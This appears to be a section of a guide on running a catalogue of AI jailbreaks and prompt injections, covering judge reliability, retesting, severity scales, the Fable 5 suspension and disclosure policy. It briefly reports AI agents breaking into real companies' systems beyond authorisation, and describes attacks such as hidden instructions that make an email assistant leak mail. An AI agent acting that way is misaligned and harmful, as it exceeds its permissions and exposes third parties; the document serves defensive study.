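For prompt injections, software can often check whether the forbidden action took place, such as an email going to the attacker. Jailbreaks are harder to score, and their measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 responses to jailbreaks, excluding obvious refusals, and had people label them. The human labels imply 73 successes, or 22%. One existing judge classified none of the responses as successes, while the accuracy figures for another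 imply that it classified 305 as successes, or 92%.

Judges disagree partly because they check for different things. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes, but one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. Of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

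Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking of models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case where a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Attackers can also influence the score. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer changed the verdicts of judges based on general chat models 39% to 88% of the time.

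Suppose an attack succeeds in 24 of 40 attempts in March. In June, after a model update, the maintainer reruns it with a new judge and gets 5 successes in 40. The model may have improved, or the new judge may be stricter. If the maintainer has kept the March answers, they can score those with the new judge too. If only 6 of them now count as successes, the results give little evidence that the model improved. The entry should therefore name the judge, its version and its threshold for success, and link to the saved answers, with access restricted if they are harmful.

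### Old attacks on new models

Several studies have replayed attacks on later models, with very different results. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to build a collection of jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then tried each collection on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks produced harmful answers on another generation.

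Not every attack in those collections had worked to begin with, so the share of working attacks that persisted could be higher. Of the attacks built against Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 still worked on Gemma 4.

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, so 44% to 46% of attacks from other generations appeared to work on Gemma 3. When Mitra required the answer to be harmful as well, the figure fell to between 4.5% and 6.7%. A maintainer using the first measure would have kept many entries open for attacks that got the model to talk about a harmful subject but not to give any harmful help.

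Prompt injections written by people seem to last longer. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed attacks from an earlier contest on models released afterwards. GPT-5 mini followed 47% of them and GPT-5, with reasoning set to high, followed 22%. These results may differ from Gemma's because an automated search can exploit one model's quirks, whereas competitors adapt tricks that have worked elsewhere. The studies also used different judges, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

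Which model an attack first beat is a useful clue to how widely it will work. The 44 attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. A maintainer with limited time should first test attacks that have beaten resistant models.

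Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues tried eleven published jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell in newer ones. But Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that success fell and then rose again. Across two automated techniques and 7,826 harmful requests, the success rate was 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% on Claude Fable 5.1. One technique, which tries to persuade the model in a single message, rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Between the same two models, the other technique's success on child-safety requests nearly halved.

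Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The ranking of the three models also depends on how many of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 was the most vulnerable when the threshold was four, but Opus 4.8 was when it was two.

*REPRO* (2026) notes that attacks on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little adaptation, but it does not measure how often. All these studies report rates for whole collections or techniques. A catalogue that tested the same entries on every model version could also show how often individual attacks stop working and later work again.

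### Statuses and when to test again

An entry needs a status for each affected system, since an attack may be fixed on one and still work on another. Five statuses are enough:

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Open | The attack works on the current system. The mitigation field may say "partly mitigated" or "no known fix". |
| Mitigated | The developer has made a known change, and at least 60 attempts since then have all failed. |
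| Not reproduced | At least 60 attempts have failed, but nobody knows of a change that would explain it. |
| Returned | The attack works again after the entry was mitigated or not reproduced. |
| Retired | Nobody offers the system any more, or the entry was a duplicate, a mistake or an invention. The page stays up, with the reason at the top. |

The minimum of 60 failures is a choice, and it leaves open a success rate of up to about 5%. That may be acceptable for an attack that produces a rude answer, but not for one that produces instructions for a weapon. At that rate, an attacker who can retry freely would need about 20 attempts on average to succeed. For the most dangerous attacks, 300 failures would be a better minimum. One success confirmed by a person is enough to reopen an entry.

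"Not reproduced" is separate from "mitigated" because an unexplained failure to reproduce an entry may come from the tester's settings or a temporary change to the service. Maintainers should be slow to retire entries when a developer withdraws a model, because other services may still offer it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

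When a developer releases a new model version, the maintainer should retest every entry for that system, including the mitigated ones. After a change to a safeguard, such as a filter or the developer's standing instructions, the maintainer should retest the attacks the safeguard was meant to stop and a sample of the others. A new tool or permission matters most for prompt injection, because an assistant that follows a hidden instruction but cannot send anything may be harmless until its developer connects it to email.

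Developers don't always announce these changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine companies explicitly flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. They propose requiring companies to disclose changes to components such as filters or tools, and to update documentation when a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drift too far. A maintainer can run a similar drift check now, and set a deadline for the next test in case the check misses something. But six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so regular testing may need permission.

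Companies that build on someone else's model can make the tests part of their own release process. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes regression tests grouped by type of risk, with a review whenever an update pushes the results past an agreed threshold.

To save money, a maintainer can stop a test at the first confirmed success, because that is enough to show that an attack still works. Only entries that keep failing need all 60 attempts. The email assistant's history might then look like this:

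| Date in 2026 | Reason for the test | Successes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | New report | 12 of 30 | Open |
| 24 March | Developer adds a filter | 3 of 60 | Open, partly mitigated |
| 9 June | New model, trained to ignore such emails | 0 of 60 | Mitigated |
| 15 September | Assistant gains a calendar tool | 1 of 14 | Returned |

The maintainer ran all 60 attempts in March to measure how much the filter had helped. The September test stopped at the first success, so the developer knows that the attack works again but needs a longer test to find out how often.

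## Ranking entries by severity when reports outrun staff

Testing a report properly takes dozens of attempts and someone to read the results. Once a catalogue becomes well known, its staff will probably receive more reports than they can test and have to choose which to test first. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, shows what can happen when a register tries to analyse everything.

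### How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

NIST used to enrich every CVE record, adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, so that security teams could decide which flaws to fix first. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before, and NIST expected the growth to continue.

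On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. It now gives priority to three groups of flaws:

- flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a US government list of flaws that attackers have used
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in software that the government defines as critical, such as programs that run with high privileges

NIST still adds other new records to the database, but labels them "Lowest Priority" and sets no date for enriching them. It moved all backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category and will return to them only as resources allow. That backlog contained no flaws from the exploited list, because NIST had always handled those first.

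NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score to a record when the organisation that submitted it has already given one. Many of those organisations are vendors scoring their own products, so users lose a second opinion like the one NIST gave on EchoLeak, which it scored differently from Microsoft. NIST used to re-examine an enriched record whenever somebody modified it, but now does so only when it knows that the change materially affects its analysis.

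The new criteria are sensible because staff can apply them without first analysing the flaw. NIST acknowledges that they may miss some high-impact flaws, and it lets users request enrichment by email. The label "Lowest Priority" is less sensible because it covers flaws that nobody at NIST has examined, and a reader could easily think NIST had examined them and found them minor. A failure catalogue should have separate labels for "not yet assessed" and "low severity".

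The maintainer of a failure catalogue would struggle to apply NIST's most useful criterion, whether attackers are already using a flaw, because jailbreaks happen in private conversations that usually only the developer can see. The maintainer therefore has to judge an attack's importance largely from the attack itself.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for that judgement, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which belong to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its strongest models in defensive security. The scale covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

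An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many |
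| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that takes an experienced prompter all day might produce an attack that a professional hacker could not have written, so it would score high for capability gain and low for ease. Capability gain is lower when only a few of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, because the attacker still has to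 supply much of the expertise.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. The final level can be higher than this but never lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
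- The developer has no near-term way to mitigate it.
- It becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed findings.

Adding the scores may seem arbitrary, but it makes some sense if the overall risk is a product:

risk = gain × breadth × ease × availability

If each score is roughly the logarithm of one factor, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. This fits Anthropic's description of the levels as logarithmic in spirit. Multiplying the factors also explains the rule for zero capability gain, since a product is zero if any factor is zero. However, Anthropic does not give this derivation, and its scores are judgements, not measured logarithms.

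A sum also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. A public jailbreak that helps attackers slightly could receive the same total as an obscure one that gives them expert help. The assessor can correct this by raising the level of the obscure jailbreak, but cannot lower the level of the public one.

The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to downplay an awkward finding after scoring it. It gives less protection against low scores on the axes themselves. In particular, a developer that gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain doesn't have to score the other axes.

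### The same behaviour, severe in 2021 and harmless now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, free software that many programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a particular kind of text. The flaw became public in December 2021, and security teams around the world rushed to fix it.

A jailbreak can become less severe as attackers' other tools improve. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe because it would have given the attacker a way into a huge number of servers. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today adds no capability. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

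A severity level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. It also needs rescoring. The ban on lowering a level does not prevent this, because it applies only within a single assessment. A new assessment starts with new scores, as in the Log4Shell example.

Levels can rise over time as well as fall. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, but gets the full score once someone posts it online. Its breadth score rises if people find more uses for it, and its ease of weaponisation score rises if someone writes a program to automate it. A maintainer should rescore an entry after any of these events, or when a widely available model becomes as capable as the jailbroken one.

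Rescoring entries on a fixed schedule helps catch changes that nobody notices. For example, the maintainer could rescore high and critical entries every month and the rest every six months. If the top two levels hold 40 entries, the lower levels hold 600, and each entry takes half an hour to rescore, this schedule would take about 70 hours a month. Rescoring all 640 every month would take 320 hours, or two people's full working time. The work goes faster if the maintainer saves the task that the jailbroken model performed and gives it to current tools when rescoring.

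If a catalogue measures severity against existing tools, its scores can fall while the danger grows. Suppose three developers release models that can find serious flaws in software. A jailbreak of any one of them scores low because it adds little to what attackers could do with the other two, even though attackers are much better equipped than they were a year earlier. An entry should therefore also state plainly what the model did, so that readers can see the absolute danger.

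An assessor could make a related mistake with a jailbreak that works on all three models, by comparing each jailbroken model with the other two jailbroken models and finding no gain. The right comparison is with what the other models do when nobody has bypassed their safeguards.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and its partners began drafting the scale after a dispute about how serious one jailbreak was. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

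#### Three positions

Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon then helped review the evidence and joined the companies drafting the severity scale.

The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the concern, and by that evening officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the concern as straightforward, because the wrong people could use a jailbreak that gets hacking help from a leading model.

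Anthropic accepted that the method got past a safeguard but denied that this made the model dangerous. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block hacking requests. Anthropic had set them to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and it calls these extra blocks a safety margin. It considers a jailbreak minor if it only gets requests in this margin past the classifiers, more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and most serious if it is universal. It rated Amazon's finding minor because weaker models could produce the same results.

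Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so treating one as grounds for a recall would stop essentially all new releases of leading models. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

#### How it ended

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that day about "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

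Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix that ended the 18-day standoff as a single filter tuned to one technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the export controls. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

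#### How the finding would score

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding offered no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. The government apparently gave more weight to someone having bypassed the safeguards at all. With an agreed scale, both sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about the standard as well as the evidence.

Anthropic's published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and it shows that those results gave attackers nothing new. The same technique might still have helped Fable 5 find harder flaws that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos-level models. An independent assessor could check this by using the technique with Fable 5 on more difficult software, then giving the same software to weaker models.

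### Two other rating systems

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The proposals differ more clearly in who is behind them, since the Forum includes OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name among its drafting partners. Ratings are more useful to customers if competing developers all use the same system, but this one would still come from the companies whose models it rates.

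0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, scores jailbreaks for its own use. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes criteria that include a jailbreak's blast radius, meaning the number of models and vendors it affects, and how easily someone can adapt it to other purposes. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* reports that staff use the scores to sort hundreds of submissions each month. The expansion added seven attributes for kinds of harm the system had not covered and connected the system to garak and PyRIT, open-source attack-testing tools from NVIDIA and Microsoft.

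When a catalogue covers many developers, its maintainer should also record blast radius, the number of companies a jailbreak affects, even when using the CJS scale. A method that works on ten companies' models requires ten warnings and perhaps ten repairs, but Anthropic's breadth axis counts only the tasks on which a jailbreak works.

### Objections to scoring

#### Developers grade themselves

Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale owned by AI developers will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's scale for its own flaws. Adam Gleave's experience at FAR.AI supports this concern. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to reports from even an established testing organisation, but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update safeguards.

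Publishing the scale helps somewhat, because outsiders can see which factors count and challenge a score. To check the score, they still need access to the model and the attack. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) reproduce reported jailbreaks and their variants, test them on models from across the industry and assess their severity. Had they been doing this in June, there would have been a second set of results before or soon after the suspension. But government agencies are not neutral either, since the NSA runs its own hacking operations and CAISI is part of the department whose secretary negotiated over Fable 5.

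Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership and suggests OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System as the most natural home. That system is at version 0.8 and also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the project and so has a stake in this suggestion. Until the industry settles on a scale, a maintainer can give their own rating next to the developer's and explain any difference. They should also keep the answers behind each rating so they can convert it later.

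#### Numbers suggest false precision

The four scores are judgements about different things, and nobody has shown that a point for discoverability matters as much as a point for capability gain, so the total can look more precise than the evidence justifies. Anthropic replies that any scoring method will be imperfect, but people still benefit from a common way to communicate approximate severity. The five broad levels also imply less precision than CVSS, which scores to a tenth of a point.

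A maintainer can reduce the problem by having two people score a sample of entries independently. If one rates a jailbreak CJS-2 and the other CJS-3, the entry should give the range and the reason for the disagreement. Often the reason will be a missing fact that someone can look up, such as whether a free tool can already do the same thing.

#### CVSS had the same trouble

For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws. Resilient Cyber reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced that approach with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action instead of a number. The newsletter cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that teams using the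 Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which predicts attacks instead of rating severity, could cover the same risk with one-eighth of the work.

CVSS worked badly for ranking reports because a flaw can be severe without anyone ever attacking it, and because the same flaw matters more in some places than in others. Anthropic's scale partly avoids the first problem by including ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which both affect the likelihood of an attack, but it doesn't avoid the second. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one jailbreak that works on both a customer service chatbot and a model that can control a company's live systems, where it could do much more damage.

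Supporters can fairly answthat CJS is meant as a common language for developers and governments, and that each organisation must still consider its own circumstances. This is a good defence of the scale, but it doesn't justify ranking entries by CJS alone, because organisations may not adjust the scores. Most never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances, according to Resilient Cyber.

### A triage rule with three examples

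A general catalogue also has to rank prompt injections, which the CJS scale does not cover. The EchoLeak injection gave an attacker access to private data but no new hacking skills. An assessor who applied the scale literally would score it zero for capability gain and stop there. The following rule therefore starts with what the attacker would get, whether expertise, data or control.

1. Assume that the report is true and work out what a successful attack would give the attacker. For a jailbreak, compare the result with what widely available tools can do. For a prompt injection, list the data that the attacker could reach and the actions that they could take.
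2. If the attacker would gain nothing, record the report with the date and do not test it yet.
3. If the result could be severe, such as damage to an essential service or the loss of many people's private data, test it within one working day, even if the attack is difficult and little known.
4. In all other cases, test it within a week if the attack is public, if an unskilled person could make it work in a few tries, or if it affects several developers. Otherwise, test it within a month.

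The rule decides only a report's place in the queue. Anyone can invent an alarming report, as the fake SQLite flaws showed, so the maintainer should not publish a severity rating until someone has reproduced the attack.

Suppose these three reports arrive on the same morning:

| Report | What the attacker gains | How easy and widespread it is | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A role-play jailbreak makes three companies' chatbots explain a famous old software flaw | Nothing, because textbooks explain it too | Popular on social media; works first time | Record it without testing |
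| A hidden instruction makes an email assistant send out its user's private mail | One person's private mail for each success | Works in 40% of attempts | Test within a week |
| A jailbreak makes one model find flaws in water-plant controllers that other tools miss | Possible control of a public water supply | Took a specialist three weeks; still confidential | Test within one day |

The role-play jailbreak comes last because it doesn't help attackers, though it would come first if the maintainer ranked reports by attention or the number of models affected. The email attack is easy enough for the one-week limit, since an attacker who sends three emails has a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6^3). The rule puts the water-plant jailbreak first because a single success could harm a whole town. Adding up its scores could give it only a modest total, since it is narrow, difficult and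 secret.

If more tests are due than staff can complete, the maintainer should mark the remaining reports "not yet assessed" and publish how many there are. Users will then know that a missing rating does not mean an attack is harmless.

The order can change later. Suppose a free model can find the same controller flaws without a jailbreak five months later. The water-plant jailbreak no longer gives attackers anything extra, so the maintainer can lower its rating. But the water plants are in more danger, because anyone can now find the flaws. The maintainer should make sure that the controllers' manufacturers know about the flaws before moving on.

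The role-play jailbreak could instead become more severe if one of the three developers releases a much stronger model, because the same trick might get that model to find flaws that nobody knows about. The maintainer should therefore recheck the untested reports after each major release, starting with techniques that are already public, because attackers will be able to try those on the new model immediately.

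## What to publish and what to share privately

After testing and ranking an entry, a maintainer has to decide who may read it. A developer repairing a model needs more detail than a customer choosing one, and attackers can read anything that customers can. Existing collections range from public databases to an exchange among six companies.

### Two public databases and a private exchange

Anyone can read the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and submit reports to it. Its 2026 rebuild narrowed its scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI, including the tools and agents built with it. According to Majumdar, the 277 new reports include CVE records for AI software, results from automated testing tools such as garak, scans of jailbreaks from 0DIN, and failures that companies such as Wiz reported. AVID still accepts new submissions only as reports. It planned a release every week or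 two.

AVID mostly gathers failures that others have already recorded. This saves readers a search, but a flaw that appears in both AVID and the CVE list may have only one source.

Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* summarises published research on attacks. In July 2026 it had 959 entries, and researchers have already based a study on it. Each entry names the systems that the original paper tested and repeats the paper's measurements, which Promptfoo has not verified unless otherwise stated. One entry describes an attack that nests a harmful request inside several layers of fiction. It lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o among the affected models, so readers can't learn from it whether the attack works on newer models.

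The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind one of the proposed severity ratings, runs a private information exchange. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six participating companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

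| | AVID | Promptfoo | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Reports on models, AI software and agents | Summaries of research on attacks | Jailbreaks and other flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities |
| Who may add | Anyone | Promptfoo, from published research | The six members |
| How entries are checked | Mostly by the original source | By the original researchers, unless the entry says otherwise | Not public |
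| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone | The six members |
| Upkeep | Rebuilt in 2026, with frequent releases planned | Last updated on 21 July 2026 | Running in May 2026, with plans to include other developers |

Members of the Forum may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. One is producing training data to close known safety gaps, so six companies can train on an attack shared through the exchange. This helps their users but makes the attack less useful for testing their models. A member that shares an attack should keep some variants back for later tests.

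Outsiders know little about how much the members use the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The May document adds that the sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document says how many items were shared, how many members contributed or which flaws they fixed. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that shares nothing faces any consequences.

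*Frontier Model Forum*, an article for business buyers that cites Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. This has little to do with jailbreaks, and all three companies gain commercially from stopping the copying. A company has less reason to tell its rivals about a weakness in its own model. The Forum could show whether members share such weaknesses by publishing yearly counts of shared flaws and repairs, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

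### SAFE, a proposed exchange for incidents

Another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, wants companies to share what happens when AI agents cause security incidents. It launched on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On 4 August it asked for comments on a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential system for aviation safety reports.

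The draft would require members to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also report a system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation, along with certain near misses. Members would have to preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

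| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, if security and legal limits allow |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

One clause in the draft closely fits the Irregular case, in which models broke into real companies while apparently treating them as part of an exercise. Under that clause, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and mistaking a real system for a simulation is no exemption. If Irregular told Google about the problem in late July, as its account suggests, Google's preliminary report would have been due in late August under a 30-day limit. News of Google's three incidents broke on 18 September. But SAFE would bind only its members, and Google,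 OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE.

SAFE would be only a partial source for a failure catalogue. Its reportable events concern unauthorised access and exposed data, so a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text would probably not qualify. It could still supply good evidence about prompt injections that caused damage. The draft also proposes publishing reusable tests and detection rules, which a maintainer could link to the relevant classes.

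#### Near misses

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that near misses will be the most valuable reports (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A successful break-in tends to become public anyway, but nobody publishes an account of an agent that tested a boundary and failed to cross it.

People disagree about whether reporting near misses should be compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum generally prefers that companies share them voluntarily, because broad legal duties could bury serious reports among trivial ones. It also warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and piloting legal protection for companies that report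 early and candidly.

Recent events support GovAI's case for wider rules. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules don't require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. If a successful break-in can fall below a reporting threshold, reports of near misses are unlikely to reach other developers that way. The Forum's worry about the volume of reports is still reasonable, and a regulator would need a way to rank them.

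#### Incentives to report

SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that report. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a licensed commercial pilot, explains why this matters. Accascina once flew into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, and reported it to NASA. NASA's system protected Accascina's identity and gave limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. NASA also cannot punish pilots and has no commercial interest in the outcome, whereas SAFE would depend on participating organisations, with governments as observers.

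A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that aviation has another advantage, because air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place even if its pilot reports nothing, while outsiders usually can't see what an AI company's agents are doing. Accascina accepted this but answered that a common record would still be better than none. Nobody can yet test this modest defence. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as a current request for comments, so it has no record of use.

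Accascina's rule for publication would also suit a failure catalogue. It keeps individual reports confidential and makes the lessons public, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The organisation whose system failed can correct errors and point out dangers, but it doesn't decide alone whether publication is safe.

### The argument over publishing full attacks

The best reason to publish an attack in full is that outsiders can check it. Berger could expose the invented SQLite flaws because their advisories included runnable demonstrations. An advisory that gave only the class of flaw and its result would have been much harder to disprove. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, requires people who submit attacks to publish them openly, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

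Publication also reaches defenders outside the private channels. A small company that runs a downloaded model behind its own chatbot doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum and may never hear of a jailbreak that the members have shared. If the full prompt were published, the company could test its chatbot the same day. Publication also puts pressure on developers to repair a flaw quickly, because they face few consequences for delay while their customers don't know about it.

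Attackers can also copy a published prompt. MLCommons suggests asking whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or money needed to exploit it. The risk is greatest for attacks that work on many models, or on downloadable models that nobody can patch centrally.

Supporters of publication can answer that attackers often have the prompt already, since Zhu and colleagues found that many jailbreaks end up on social media. This is a good reason not to hide a prompt that thousands of people have read, but a weaker reason to publish a searchable catalogue, because the catalogue would save attackers the work of finding out which of those prompts still succeed and on which models.

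Publication also makes a prompt less useful as a test. Developers gather training data from the public web, so a model may learn to refuse the published prompts without becoming more resistant to similar ones. Suppose a maintainer has 400 prompts of one class, publishes 200 and keeps the rest private. A model initially fails on 30% of each half. A year later, its successor fails on 2% of the published prompts and 25% of the private ones. Anyone who used only the published half would think the developer had almost solved the problem. A published judge has a similar weakness, since a developer can adjust a model's answers until the judge accepts them.

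The arguments for publishing apply to different parts of an entry. Pressure on a developer comes mainly from the system's name, the success rate and the date, none of which gives an attacker a usable prompt. Defenders need the prompt, but a maintainer can send it privately to those who identify themselves. The prompt needs to be public only if complete strangers are to check the result. A maintainer should therefore publish results by default and publish prompts only when they add little danger, for example because the prompt is already widespread or its worst result is a rude answer.

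### What it costs to hold details back

Each way of restricting an entry makes it harder for outsiders to check. The simplest restriction is to publish the attack's class and result but withhold the prompt. MLCommons does this and also withholds the names of the specific attacks, the code that produces them and the details of how its judge works. Outsiders can write their own attacks of the same class, but if the entry lists a 40% success rate and they get 5%, it is hard to tell whether the entry is wrong or their prompts are weaker.

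A maintainer can reduce this drawback slightly by publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompt combined with a long random code. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the original text can recompute, but that doesn't reveal the text. A reviewer who later receives the prompt and the code can confirm that the maintainer hasn't changed the prompt since publishing the hash, but not that the prompt worked.

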